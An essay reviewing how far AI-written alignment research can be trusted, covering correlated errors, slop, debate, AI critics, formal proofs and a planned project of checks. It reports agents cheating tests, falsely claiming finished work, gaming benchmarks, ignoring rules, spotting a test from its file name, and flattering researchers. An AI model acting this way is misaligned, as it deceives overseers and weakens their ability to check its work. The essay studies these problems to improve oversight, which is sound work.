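A safety assessment draws on many results. If 13.6% of the results in a large body of work are wrong and the errors are unrelated, the chance that at least one of ten results is wrong is about 77%. At 19.1%, it is about 88%. In either case, a sensible assessment has to remain sound even if a few results are wrong. It can if the errors are scattered and point in different directions, but Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors in AI-produced research won't follow this pattern.

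### Why errors might survive in alignment research

Bowkis and colleagues assume that the AI agents are not scheming, by which they mean covertly pursuing a hidden goal. They imagine a chain of assessments in which each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next generation is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, developers deploy the new agents, which then help assess the generation after them. One overconfident estimate could therefore lead to a scheming model helping to write the next assessment.

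Bowkis and colleagues identify two hard-to-supervise tasks central to this process: deciding what the proxies imply about the model, and combining many pieces of evidence whose uncertainties are related. They use an example from physics to support the claim that experts can collectively misjudge such things. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, and abandoned the idea only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Physicists could correct their mistake because they could test the idea by experiment. Bowkis and colleagues think this kind of correction works less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. In alignment, researchers might learn that an assessment was overoptimistic only when the model causes harm.

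That is the best argument for the last of the five steps, but it applies to some claims more than others. People use current models every day, so if a fix for deception fails in one of them, someone will probably notice. Bowkis and colleagues themselves say that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models state their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Feedback is missing mainly for claims about models that nobody has built yet, or that developers consider too dangerous to test under real conditions.

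People also make undetected errors when they work without AI. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons why errors in AI-produced research would be harder to find, but some of these reasons have much more evidence than others.

**Selection for human approval.** Developers train agents partly on whether people approve of their work, so the errors that survive are the ones people don't see. For example, an agent might make 100 errors, 50 obvious and 50 subtle. If reviewers catch 90% of the obvious errors and 10% of the subtle ones, 50 get through. If training then removes all the obvious errors and none of the subtle ones, the agent makes half as many errors, but 45 still get through. The false-acceptance rate, the share of errors that reviewers miss, rises from 50% to 90%. Training can also make the subtle errors more convincing, as happened in the experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues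 on reading and programming tasks. This mechanism has the most direct evidence of any on the list.

Reviewers learn from experience what mistakes people make, but AI agents may make different ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of an agent that writes a test for scheming and saves it in a file called "scheming_test.py". The model could read the name and realise it is being tested. A human researcher would be unlikely to make this mistake. Reviewers who have heard of it can look for it, but models can also recognise who wrote a text from clues that people don't notice, so a model might spot a test through details no reviewer would think to check. These examples show that such mistakes are possible, but not how common they are.

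Agents produce more research than people do, so there are more errors in total and reviewers have to work faster. A safety assessment could also cite far more studies than anyone can read.

**Arguments that people cannot follow.** An alignment solution for very capable AI might depend on concepts that no person understands, in which case no reviewer could find an error in it. This is a prediction about future research, and current evidence neither confirms nor refutes it.

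The paper also cites findings that, on impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default and GPT-5.5 claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. Developers have since released newer models, and impossible tasks are an extreme case. Bowkis and colleagues accept that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, but they worry that models will keep making them on work where a false claim of success is much harder to expose.

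They expect the problem to grow once agents also choose how to measure success. At present, people usually invent the score, such as the share of a performance gap that a method recovers, and agents try to raise it. If an agent invented a subtly flawed score, the flaw would carry over into every later study that used it. Careful review of each study would not help, because each would have been carried out as planned.

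Chen and colleagues took this argument into account when they chose tasks for their automated researchers. They picked alignment failures that already had public benchmarks, so they could evaluate methods by an objective score rather than a person's fallible judgment. This was a reasonable way to avoid hard-to-supervise tasks, but someone still had to judge whether the benchmarks measured the right thing, and a few of the agents tried to game the scores.

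### Checks that share a blind spot

A natural response to unreliable reviewers is to use more of them. If each of five reviewers misses a given flaw 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five miss it is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%.

Now suppose that 20% of flaws lie in a blind spot that all five reviewers share, so that everyone misses them. To keep each reviewer's overall miss rate at 30%, let each one independently miss 12.5% of the other flaws:

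miss rate of one reviewer = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3

chance that all five miss = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125⁵ ≈ 0.2

All five now miss the same flaw about 20% of the time, some 80 times as often as before. Testing the reviewers one at a time would not reveal the difference, because each still misses 30% of flaws. Adding more reviewers with the same blind spot wouldn't help much either, since two already bring the rate down to about 21% and no number of them can bring it below 20%. Replacing one of the five with someone who also misses 30% of flaws but doesn't have the blind spot would cut the rate to about 6%.

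The 20% is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure for people or AI systems that review alignment research. But there are good reasons to think it isn't zero. Bowkis and colleagues name three sources of shared error. First, copies of a model have the same weights (the numbers set in training), and even different agents may have learned from the same data or the same flawed reward. Second, human reviewers share biases. Third, studies share methods and assumptions no matter who carries them out.

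Shared assumptions can produce a wrong safety assessment even when every study in it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give some evidence that a new model is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. As an illustration, suppose a team starts by giving the model a 20% chance of scheming, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming as if it is. If the team treats the papers as independent, it multiplies the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and its estimate of the chance of scheming falls to about 0.02%.

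But perhaps the team, having read all ten, should still allow a 10% chance that the common theory is wrong and the papers therefore mean nothing. In that case the chance of scheming is still 20%:

chance of scheming ≈ 0.9 × 0.02% + 0.1 × 20% ≈ 2%

The true risk is more than 80 times what the team calculated, even though no paper contains a mistake. Ten more papers based on the same theory would barely change the risk, while one equally strong paper that didn't depend on the theory would cut it to about 1%.

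A team won't know all of the assumptions its evidence shares, and some connections are hard to see in any pair of papers. Connections can also appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to interfere with its own training, in which case every study that had ruled this out as beyond current models would fail at the same time. A team could simplify the task by having an agent pick a few key papers to rely on, but it would then have to trust the agent's choice. Forecasters and engineers who write safety cases for other technologies also have to combine related evidence, so alignment researchers can borrow their methods, such as diagrams that map which pieces of evidence depend on each other.

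### Plausible but poor research as the main danger

Some alignment researchers think undetected bad work is a greater threat than deliberate sabotage. In *The Case Against AI Control Research*, John Wentworth (2025) described the path to disaster he considers most typical. A company builds AI that can greatly speed up research, and its alignment team asks it how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The AI produces what Wentworth calls slop, a proposal that looks fine at first glance but doesn't work. The team cannot test it on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and has experience only with weaker models. The team concludes the problem is solved, and the company goes ahead.

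He sketches several variations. In one, the AI flatters the researchers with clever arguments that their favourite ideas will succeed. In another, a researcher asks the AI to attack its own proposal and gets back arguments that sound good but have subtle and fatal gaps. This happens because it is much easier to find an argument that persuades these particular researchers than to solve the problem. In a third, someone examines the AI and correctly concludes that it isn't scheming, but this doesn't show that its proposal works.

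Wentworth considers 2% to 20% a sensible estimate of the chance that such an early AI schemes successfully, but he thinks most of the danger comes from elsewhere. He supports this judgement about the future with a coherent story rather than data. The story does not involve how much time anyone thinks AI has saved, so the case for worrying about AI-aided alignment research would be about as strong if every developer in METR's trial had judged their own speed correctly.

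Abram Demski (2025), in *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, supported Wentworth with his own experience of using AI for mathematics. Claude 3.5 was the first model whose false proofs fooled him for a while, and those from OpenAI's o1 fooled him for even longer. He concluded that models were becoming convincing faster than they were becoming correct. His evidence about proofs is now old, since models have become far better at mathematics. Demski also noted that he could always ask for a version of a proof that a computer can check. There is no computer-checkable version of an argument about how a future model will behave.

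He also describes watching a software developer try a tool that promised to build whole applications from a prompt. After a few simple examples, the developer said it was like magic. Over the next few hours, the developer's messages grew gradually less excited, until hardly any enthusiasm remained. Demski fears that with better tools, this disillusionment will take months or years. This is only one anecdote, but the developer made the same kind of mistake as participants in the timing trials, forming a first impression that the evidence didn't support, and corrected it by continuing to use the tool.

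One commenter replied that AI that produces slop is just AI that doesn't work very well. If its safety ideas sound good but fail, its ideas for making AI more powerful should fail too, and no superintelligence would follow. Demski answered that the two kinds of idea get different feedback. A company can quickly test whether a change makes a model perform better, and discard it if it doesn't, but can't quickly test what the change will lead to several generations later. This answer is convincing, but it narrows the claim. Slop is dangerous when an idea has good immediate effects and bad later ones, which is true of only some alignment research.

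### Judging empirical work like ordinary science

Carlsmith takes the evaluation problem seriously but thinks it is worst in conceptual research. In some other areas, people can measure progress with a number, such as a model's accuracy at predicting text. Ordinary science involves vaguer questions, such as whether an experiment was well designed and how to interpret it, but scientists have a good record of answering them. He credits this to experiments that can contradict a theory and to formal methods such as mathematics. He notes that progress is harder when these are scarce, as in neuroscience, where researchers have limited access to a working brain.

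He thinks most empirical alignment research is like ordinary science, and that people should be able to evaluate it about as well as they evaluate biology or physics. He is also reassured that AI companies need to solve the same problem to automate their other research, which gives them a commercial reason to work on it. He admits that the solution may come too late, after AI has begun to improve itself quickly.

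Carlsmith also points out that people can evaluate the process behind a piece of work as well as the work itself. They might study how an AI behaves on questions with known answers, or look inside it for signs of deception, and use the results to decide how far to trust it on questions without known answers. He proposes automating empirical research first and using large amounts of it to improve these methods before relying on AI for conceptual work.

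This is a good answer to anyone who expects slop everywhere, but a weaker one to Bowkis and colleagues, because Carlsmith grants that combining many results into an accurate estimate of risk is at least partly conceptual. He is cautiously optimistic that people could do this for AI at about the level of a top human researcher without major conceptual advances. Both sides therefore accept that people can check an experiment, but they disagree about how badly people might misjudge what all the experiments mean together.

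Leike is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that alignment researchers already have numerical measures of progress for much of their work, and that they will be able to read and understand what a human-level AI researcher does because it will be working in their area of expertise. He also reports that Anthropic spent a good part of 2025 on helping people supervise hard fuzzy tasks and made little progress. But he doesn't think this has to delay automation, because alignment researchers spend only a very small fraction of their time on decisions that require research taste.

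However, the time a decision takes is a poor guide to how much depends on it. A team might decide in ten minutes that a benchmark measures deception, then spend six months on experiments that are worthless if it doesn't. One reader objected to Leike that researchers make such judgements throughout their work, even when choosing what to plot and which patterns to mention, and that closely related models would get them wrong in the same way. Leike agreed that shared errors were a concern, but he expects people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice the errors and instruct the agents to avoid them. Because people have to notice the errors first, this works only for errors that the reviewers don't share with the models.

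### Training AI to see further than its reviewers

Joshua Clymer's *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* (2025) tries to answer the objection, which he summarises as "garbage-in, garbage-out". The objection is that people want AI's help because they can't solve the problem, so an AI trained on their judgments will repeat their mistakes. Clymer recalls that people in 2021 could hardly tell whether Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano was right about how suddenly AI would become powerful. AI might make equally reasonable points on both sides of such a question and leave everyone just as confused.

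He proposes rewarding good methods of inquiry instead of agreeable conclusions. Graders would score how an agent responds to evidence and whether it identifies the important uncertainties, on questions where they have no strong opinions of their own. For example, he suggests asking how student loan policies will affect university enrolment rather than whether guns should be legal. Developers would then test whether the skill carries over to harder problems. They could withhold everything written after 2020 during training and see whether the agents rediscover the main results of the following years.

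Clymer doesn't claim that this would work without further effort. It fails if the agents care about approval for its own sake, because they would then look like honest inquirers only as long as that won approval. He also sets a relative standard, arguing that relying on the agents is no worse than relying on people if the agents are about as earnest as human researchers and better at research. That is enough to decide who should do the research, but not whether the result is good enough to justify releasing a model, since people and agents could both fall short and a developer can also wait.

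Commenters thought Clymer had misread the word "slop". One wrote that it means work that is subtly bad and hard to tell from good work, not just bad work. Clymer replied that agents trained to look for subtle mistakes would find them, to the extent that people can identify such mistakes during training. His reply doesn't address the mistakes that people can't identify, which are the ones his critics had in mind.

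Yudkowsky had put the difficulty more concretely in a comment on Clymer's earlier post, *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025). He imagined a charitable foundation that believes in 2020 that human-level AI will arrive around 2050. It holds essay contests to find its mistakes, but its judges always give the prize to someone reassuring. He asked how the foundation could use those judges' verdicts to train an AI that would tell it the date is groundless.

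Clymer first answered with a chain of small steps. An AI would imitate a top researcher doing three months of work, many copies of it would check an AI that imitates six months of work, and so on up to decades. Another commenter objected that some thinking can't be divided among people who each have only a little time, and that the organisation Ought had already tried roughly this without success. Clymer conceded that the scheme was probably far from the best and said he had meant it only as an illustration. He expected developers to instead train AI mostly on artificial tasks with known answers, with some human supervision at the end.

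That would give the foundation an AI with an excellent record on questions whose answers people can check. The record is evidence of how well the AI can predict the date of human-level AI, or judge the safety of a new model, only to the extent that its skill transfers to those questions. Bowkis and colleagues explain that this transfer is hard to confirm because measuring it directly would require someone who could check the answers to the hard questions too.

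## Tests of methods for catching errors

Researchers have tested several ways to help people review an AI's work when they can't confirm its answers to the hardest questions. A useful method lowers the false-acceptance rate without making reviewers reject much more correct work, and it takes less time than redoing the job. Few experiments measure all of these effects, and the human reviewers were mostly members of the public.

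### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who see an AI's answer straight away may never think the question through. In an answer-first design, they commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's, so a disagreement gives them a reason to look more closely.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this and two similar designs on 199 online workers. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient, with the last three designs combined as "delayed".

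| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Delaying the suggestion cut false acceptance by a quarter, but on questions the AI got wrong, people still did much worse than those who had no AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed because this gain was offset on questions the AI got right, where the figures imply that accuracy fell from about 72% to 67%. The three delayed designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first to simply waiting.

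Buçinca and colleagues also found that people who liked or trusted the system more did worse when it was wrong. A laboratory that chose its review tools by staff preference could therefore pick the less effective ones. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), a later paper on AI-assisted writing, warns against the opposite mistake of adding too much friction, which can overload people and make their work worse.

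People still defer to the AI when they answer a question themselves first. In *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 192 people each answered four questions on law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. They then questioned an early GPT model and could revise their answers, which took about seven minutes per question. The model's answer was right for three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right.

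Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the 75% they would have scored by copying the model. Of the 192 questions the model got wrong, they got 72 right, and in 20 of those cases the model had switched to the right answer during the conversation. The totals imply that they also missed about 18% of the questions the model got right. Everyone answered before consulting the model, so the experiment can't show whether answering first helped.

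Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before their conversation. The arguments made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but not clearly more accurate overall, and their stated probabilities were further from the truth. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

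Answering before seeing the AI's answer takes little effort when the question is about a photograph of a meal. A researcher can't run a week of experiments by hand before opening an agent's report, but could write down the expected result and what would count against it. Neither experiment tested this easier method.

### Showing how sure the model is

Flagging a model's least confident answers could also help reviewers by prompting them to check those answers more carefully. In one of their designs, Buçinca and colleagues showed the AI's percentage confidence with its suggestion whenever that confidence was low. People did no better with this display than with the explanation alone, though the groups were small and the confidence figures came from a simulated AI.

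Whether such a display helps depends on how well the model can spot its own mistakes. Suppose an AI gives 20 wrong answers and a reviewer normally catches 40% of them, accepting 12. With the display, the reviewer catches 80% of the wrong answers that the model flags as uncertain, but checks the rest less carefully and catches only 10% of them. If the model flags 14 of the 20, the reviewer accepts about eight wrong answers. If it flags only six, the reviewer accepts about 14, two more than without the display.

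### AI critics and the flaws they invent

An AI critic reads a piece of work and lists its faults. The reviewer can then check a specific complaint, which is usually easier than searching for a fault.

AI saves time most clearly on the narrow task of checking warnings from the software that companies use to scan code for possible bugs. Many of these warnings are false. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), an industry study, the best AI method sorted real warnings from false ones with 93% to 94% accuracy, and AI explanations cut the average time a person needed to check a warning from about ten minutes to three. The study mainly covered memory errors, which follow fairly clear patterns, and the AI could not find bugs that the scanner had missed. Faster checks are also not necessarily better, because a reviewer could save time by believing a wrong explanation.

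Critics also report flaws that don't exist. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that language models often conclude that correct code fails to meet its requirements, and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. False alarms can use up all of reviewers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty program after AI-written submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%, according to *Refute-or-Promote* (2026). If 5% of reports are real and each takes ten minutes to check, reviewers spend an average of 200 minutes for each real bug they find.

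Adding more critics does not reliably remove the false alarms. *Refute-or-Promote* describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents unanimously endorsed a false claim of a security flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, even though some of them had been assigned to attack the claim. A single practical test refuted it. One case can't establish an error rate, but it suggests that a team should run a test, where possible, before asking for another opinion.

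AI critics make both kinds of error, rejecting good code and passing bad code, and which one they make depends partly on who wrote the code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that AI judges underestimated the correctness of human-written code and were more likely to overestimate that of AI-written code. When they passed faulty code, the most common reason (37% of cases) was that they failed to notice wrong behaviour, such as a missing check that the instructions explicitly asked for. A laboratory whose agents write most of its code should worry more about judges passing bad code than about them rejecting good code.

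Logic bugs make a program do the wrong thing without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) compared four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. This result and the finding about elaborate prompts are reasons to try simply asking a model to find faults before building a complicated reviewing system.

These tests mostly scored the critic on its own. A safety team needs to know whether its reviewers accept fewer wrong results when they have a critic, and that depends on whether they can tell the real problems it finds from the ones it invents.

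### Debate before a judge

In a debate, two equally capable AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a person or weaker model picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed the method in 2018, hoping that refuting a lie would be easier than telling one convincingly. A judge who could not find the flaw in an argument might still recognise it once the other side pointed it out.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large test with human judges. It reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. About half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In the main experiment, people chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each copy had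 three turns of up to 100 words, so a judge read at most about 600 words.

In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one assigned answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Debate did better, but less clearly than the gains suggest, because its group happened to start lower. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so chance could explain the nine-point gap between their final scores. Even after a debate, people were wrong about 42% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

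Combining several judges' verdicts after the debate, with more weight for confident ones, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Group discussion did not help. Among judges who were at least 75% confident after a debate, 74% were right, compared with 61% of all judges. A team could act only on confident verdicts, but it would need another way to settle the rest.

An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate raised people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

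Results with AI judges are less consistent. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though this drop could be due to chance, and that of Gemma-3-4B, a small model, fell from 72% to 48%. A laboratory that replaced its human judges with cheaper models could therefore lose the benefit of debate without noticing.

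The older studies that Carro and colleagues review suggest that debate helps when the debaters can read a text that the judge can't see, because they can quote evidence the judge lacks. Without that advantage, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. Another study found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

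*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests by Engels and colleagues of four kinds of oversight game. Debate succeeded most often for a given gap in skill between the AI and its supervisor, but every method succeeded less often as the AI became stronger. Training on debate reduced reward hacking in one experiment, but in another the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

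### Review by a different model

A team can have one company's model review the work of another company's model, in the hope that the two make different mistakes. This takes people little extra time, but different models often make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. This happened more often with models from the same developer and with more accurate models. As models improve, using one to check another may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining mistakes.

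*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts numbers on the problem for AI judges. The errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.24 in one set of judges. Two judges trained from the same base model with different random starting points had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39. A standard formula converts such a correlation (r) into the number of independent judges that a panel of n is worth:

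effective number of judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.24, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.2 independent ones, and no panel is equivalent to more than 4.2. Picking judges from different model families did not reliably help, because the benefit differed between the two datasets.

Using a different kind of model as the judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with models built specifically to make decisions, and found that both made errors in the same places. Some of these shared errors may come from the reference answers, since the human raters who supplied them sometimes disagreed with each other.

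Mixing models still seems better than using copies of one. When Carro and colleagues had seven AI judges discuss a debate, the accuracy of panels of different models rose from 58% to 64%, while that of panels of Claude Sonnet 4 alone fell from 51% to 48%. In three-judge panels of identical models, a judge who alone had the right answer gave it up 26% of the time, compared with 18% for a judge who alone had the wrong answer. In mixed panels, lone judges were more likely to give up a wrong answer than a right one. The mixed panels also had varied personas, which may explain part of the difference.

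### Machine-checked proof

A proof checker such as Lean or Rocq is a program that uses fixed rules to check whether each step of a proof follows from the definitions and assumptions, so persuasive writing has no effect on it. It will almost never accept an invalid proof, but it will reject a correct argument until someone has filled in every step.

A proof checker confirms only that the formal statement follows logically. It can't establish whether the statement expresses what people meant, or whether the mathematical model matches the real program (Tolmach and Klaus, *The proof is in the spec*, 2026).

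One test of AI systems that translate ordinary mathematics into Lean included a deliberately false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, since adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. One system's translation specified that x was a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5. Since any conclusion follows logically from an impossible premise, the translated step was a theorem that Lean would accept.

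Such mistranslations are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent that wrote formal statements of graduate-level mathematics. Of these statements, 89.5% passed Lean's checks but only 60.5% matched the original meaning. In another study, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications. Tolmach and Klaus work for a formal verification company, so they have a commercial interest in careful specifications, but these figures come from other researchers.

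The largest recent example is a project by Anthropic and the verification company Theorem, which Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes. Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source software libraries. The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), it worked as follows:

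1. Software automatically turned each fuzz test into a formal statement that no input of up to 64 megabytes would make the program fail.
2. Claude wrote a proof of that statement for the compiled program, the machine instructions that a processor runs.
3. Rocq checked the proof.

The proofs came to about 180 million lines, far more than anyone could read. While writing them, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a memory error in libexpat, a library that reads XML files.

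This design narrows both of the gaps that Tolmach and Klaus describe. Programmers had already written the tests, so Claude did not have to invent the property, and a proof about compiled code does not depend on an AI's summary of what the code does. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs guarantee the program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. But the guarantee covers only 239 starting points in the libraries and assumes a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system.

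A program proven never to crash may still give the wrong answer. For example, a script that counts how often a model lies could be proven never to crash and still count every refusal as a lie. Ruling out that error would require a formal definition of a lie, which is the hard part. For some programs, correct behavior has already been formally defined. Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression tool, follows the published standard for its data format.

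Errors can also occur in parts of a program that a proof does not cover. jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports on 105 million test runs of a program with proofs in Lean. The tests found no memory errors in the application code, but they found two bugs in parts that the proofs did not cover.

AI has changed how people spend their time on formal verification. Experts needed years to verify seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof of a property of the company's payment rules that took four person-weeks in July 2025, when agents were much less help. Now that AI can write the proofs, most of the remaining human work is deciding what to prove and checking that the formal statement expresses it correctly.

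### Which methods suit which work

The table matches these methods to the kinds of work in alignment research.

| Kind of work | Methods with the best support | What the experiments leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Code | running a test for the suspected fault, AI critics for narrow kinds of bug, proofs of stated properties | whether reviewers with an AI critic accept fewer faulty programs |
| Experiments | the same methods, for the code only | whether any method helps people judge the design or the interpretation |
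| Formal proofs | a proof checker, with a person reading the statement | how often people notice that a statement differs from what they meant |
| Conceptual arguments | none tested directly; debate about scientific facts comes closest | whether debate helps when experts disagree about the answer |

There is the least evidence that these methods work for conceptual arguments and for interpreting experiments. Bowkis and colleagues explain why debate might not work for these tasks. A debate can narrow a large question to a smaller one for the judge, but the smaller one may still be a matter of judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about a new model. Debate also treats a conclusion as a chain of deductions, while a safety assessment combines many uncertain results whose errors are related.

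They suggest two ways to test methods on such questions. One is to give non-experts questions that only experts can answer reliably. The experiments on law, medicine and science did roughly this, but their questions had a single factual answer. The other is to use research problems that people solved after a model's training data ends, so the experimenters know the outcome but it isn't in the training data. Reviewers could then judge which of several AI-written interpretations of the early results was right, with and without a critic or a debate.

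## A plan of checks for an AI-assisted alignment project

Alignment teams already have to decide how far to trust AI-written work, and can't wait for those experiments. They could combine the better-supported methods into a routine that starts before the project's first experiment and ends with the wording of the conclusion. Researchers have tried some of the proposed checks separately, but nobody seems to have tested them together on a working alignment team.

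In an invented project, Dev and Elena want to find out whether a new training method makes a small language model less deceptive. AI agents write the code, run the experiments and draft the conclusion, while Dev directs the agents and Elena reviews their work. Farid, from another team, helps for a few hours a week. Dev and Elena expect the project to take 600 hours, or eight weeks for the two of them, and think it would take 800 hours without AI.

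They use the definition of deception from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), the paper on Anthropic's August 2026 project. Under this definition, a model is deceptive when, under pressure, it states something it privately knows to be false. In each test conversation, they therefore ask the model the same factual question twice. They ask it neutrally first, to find out what the model believes, and then again with a reason to lie, such as a customer who will cancel an order on hearing the truth.

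### Fixing the predictions and hiding the test

Before the agents start, Dev writes down what he expects and how he will analyse the results:

- The main comparison is between the trained model and a control model, which is a copy that gets the same amount of ordinary training.
- He predicts that the trained model will lie in at least ten percentage points fewer conversations and answer honestly in at least five points more.
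- The agents will train each model three times from different random starting points, and the write-up will include every run.

Dev sends the plan to Farid, who keeps a dated copy. Dev can still follow up on a surprising result, but he has to label it as unplanned and test it on new conversations before relying on it.

Chen and colleagues built a similar rule into their software. Each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before training began. The software then posted that text unchanged alongside the result, so the agent could not invent a new rationale afterwards. Their results don't show how much difference this made, but decisions made after the fact are a problem in agents' research. David Africa, who reviewed one of the two agent-written papers in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, wrote that the paper's results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices".

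Elena then writes 500 test conversations and stores them on a computer that the agents can't reach. The agents get a separate practice set. Telling them to leave the test alone would not be enough. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that agents in the same study ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring, how often to get a review and how long the paper could be. Chen and colleagues used the computer's operating system to keep their held-out data away from the agents. They also tied each approval to the exact code that the monitor had read, so an agent that edited its code had to apply again.

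A hidden test becomes less useful each time someone uses it to make a choice. Chen and colleagues chose which of their leading methods to examine further by their scores on the held-out benchmark. They therefore treated that benchmark as part of the selection and used the Petri audits, which had played no part in it, as the final test. Dev's team can keep its final test separate from selection with less work, by choosing one method on the practice set and running the hidden test once.

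AI research systems may not keep to this on their own. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) studied how two such systems chose which of their experiments to report. They gave each system five candidate experiments, then swapped the test scores so that the candidate with the best training results had the worst test score. Both systems favoured candidates with high test scores even when the other results were poor.

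### Timing the work and rating its value

The team's forecast of a 200-hour saving is a guess that other groups' experiments can't confirm. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis of METR's first trial, estimated what repeated trials might find if the effect of AI varied between settings as much as effects do in medical and economic trials. Plausible results ranged from tasks taking 55% less time with AI to taking 193% more.

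Dev and Elena could record four estimates for each task. Before starting, they forecast how long it will take with AI and how long it would take without. After finishing, but before looking at the log, they estimate how long it took and how long it would have taken without AI. The log records their active time separately from the time that passed while agents ran. If Dev remembers working for 100 minutes and the log shows 130, he has misremembered how long he worked. If his memory is accurate but he now thinks the task would have taken four hours without AI, when he had forecast two, his view of unaided work has changed. METR's first trial could not separate these errors.

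The team has to do some tasks without AI to learn how long they take that way. Each Monday, Dev lists five small tasks, such as cleaning a dataset or writing a plotting script, and sends the list to Farid. Farid then randomly draws which tasks Dev and Elena must do without AI, at a rate of one in four. The list has to come before the draw because developers may otherwise hold tasks back. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a developer admitted doing this with tasks that felt too important or too daunting to risk doing without AI.

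Two further rules would protect the comparison. A task stays in the group Farid drew for it, even if someone abandons it, and the team reports how many tasks it abandoned in each group. Work in both groups has to meet the same standard for tests and documentation, because some developers in METR's follow-up said the quality of their work depended on whether they could use AI.

Eight weeks would give the team 40 tasks, ten of them without AI, which is too few to measure a modest effect. If actual times typically differ from forecasts by a factor of about 1.8, and the team found no average difference between the two groups, the true effect could still be anything from 35% less time with AI to 54% more. Splitting the tasks evenly would mean doing ten more without AI and would narrow this range only slightly, to between 31% less and 45% more. But even ten tasks without AI could refute someone's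 impression that AI made them three times as fast, which would mean 67% less time.

If Dev and Elena refuse to work without AI, Farid could assign them an older model instead, as METR did in its fixed-task pilot, but the comparison would then show only how much the newer model adds over the older one.

Farid also rates the value of each output, without knowing how long it took or whether AI made it, so that apparent effort can't influence him. He can ask himself how many hours of his own work he would give up to have it. He might give up an afternoon for a clean set of test conversations and nothing for an interactive dashboard of lie rates, even if the dashboard would have taken Dev a week by hand. METR likewise recommends asking people other than those who did the work. Some research proves useful only later, so Farid should repeat the ratings after a few months.

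### Rebuilding the key result

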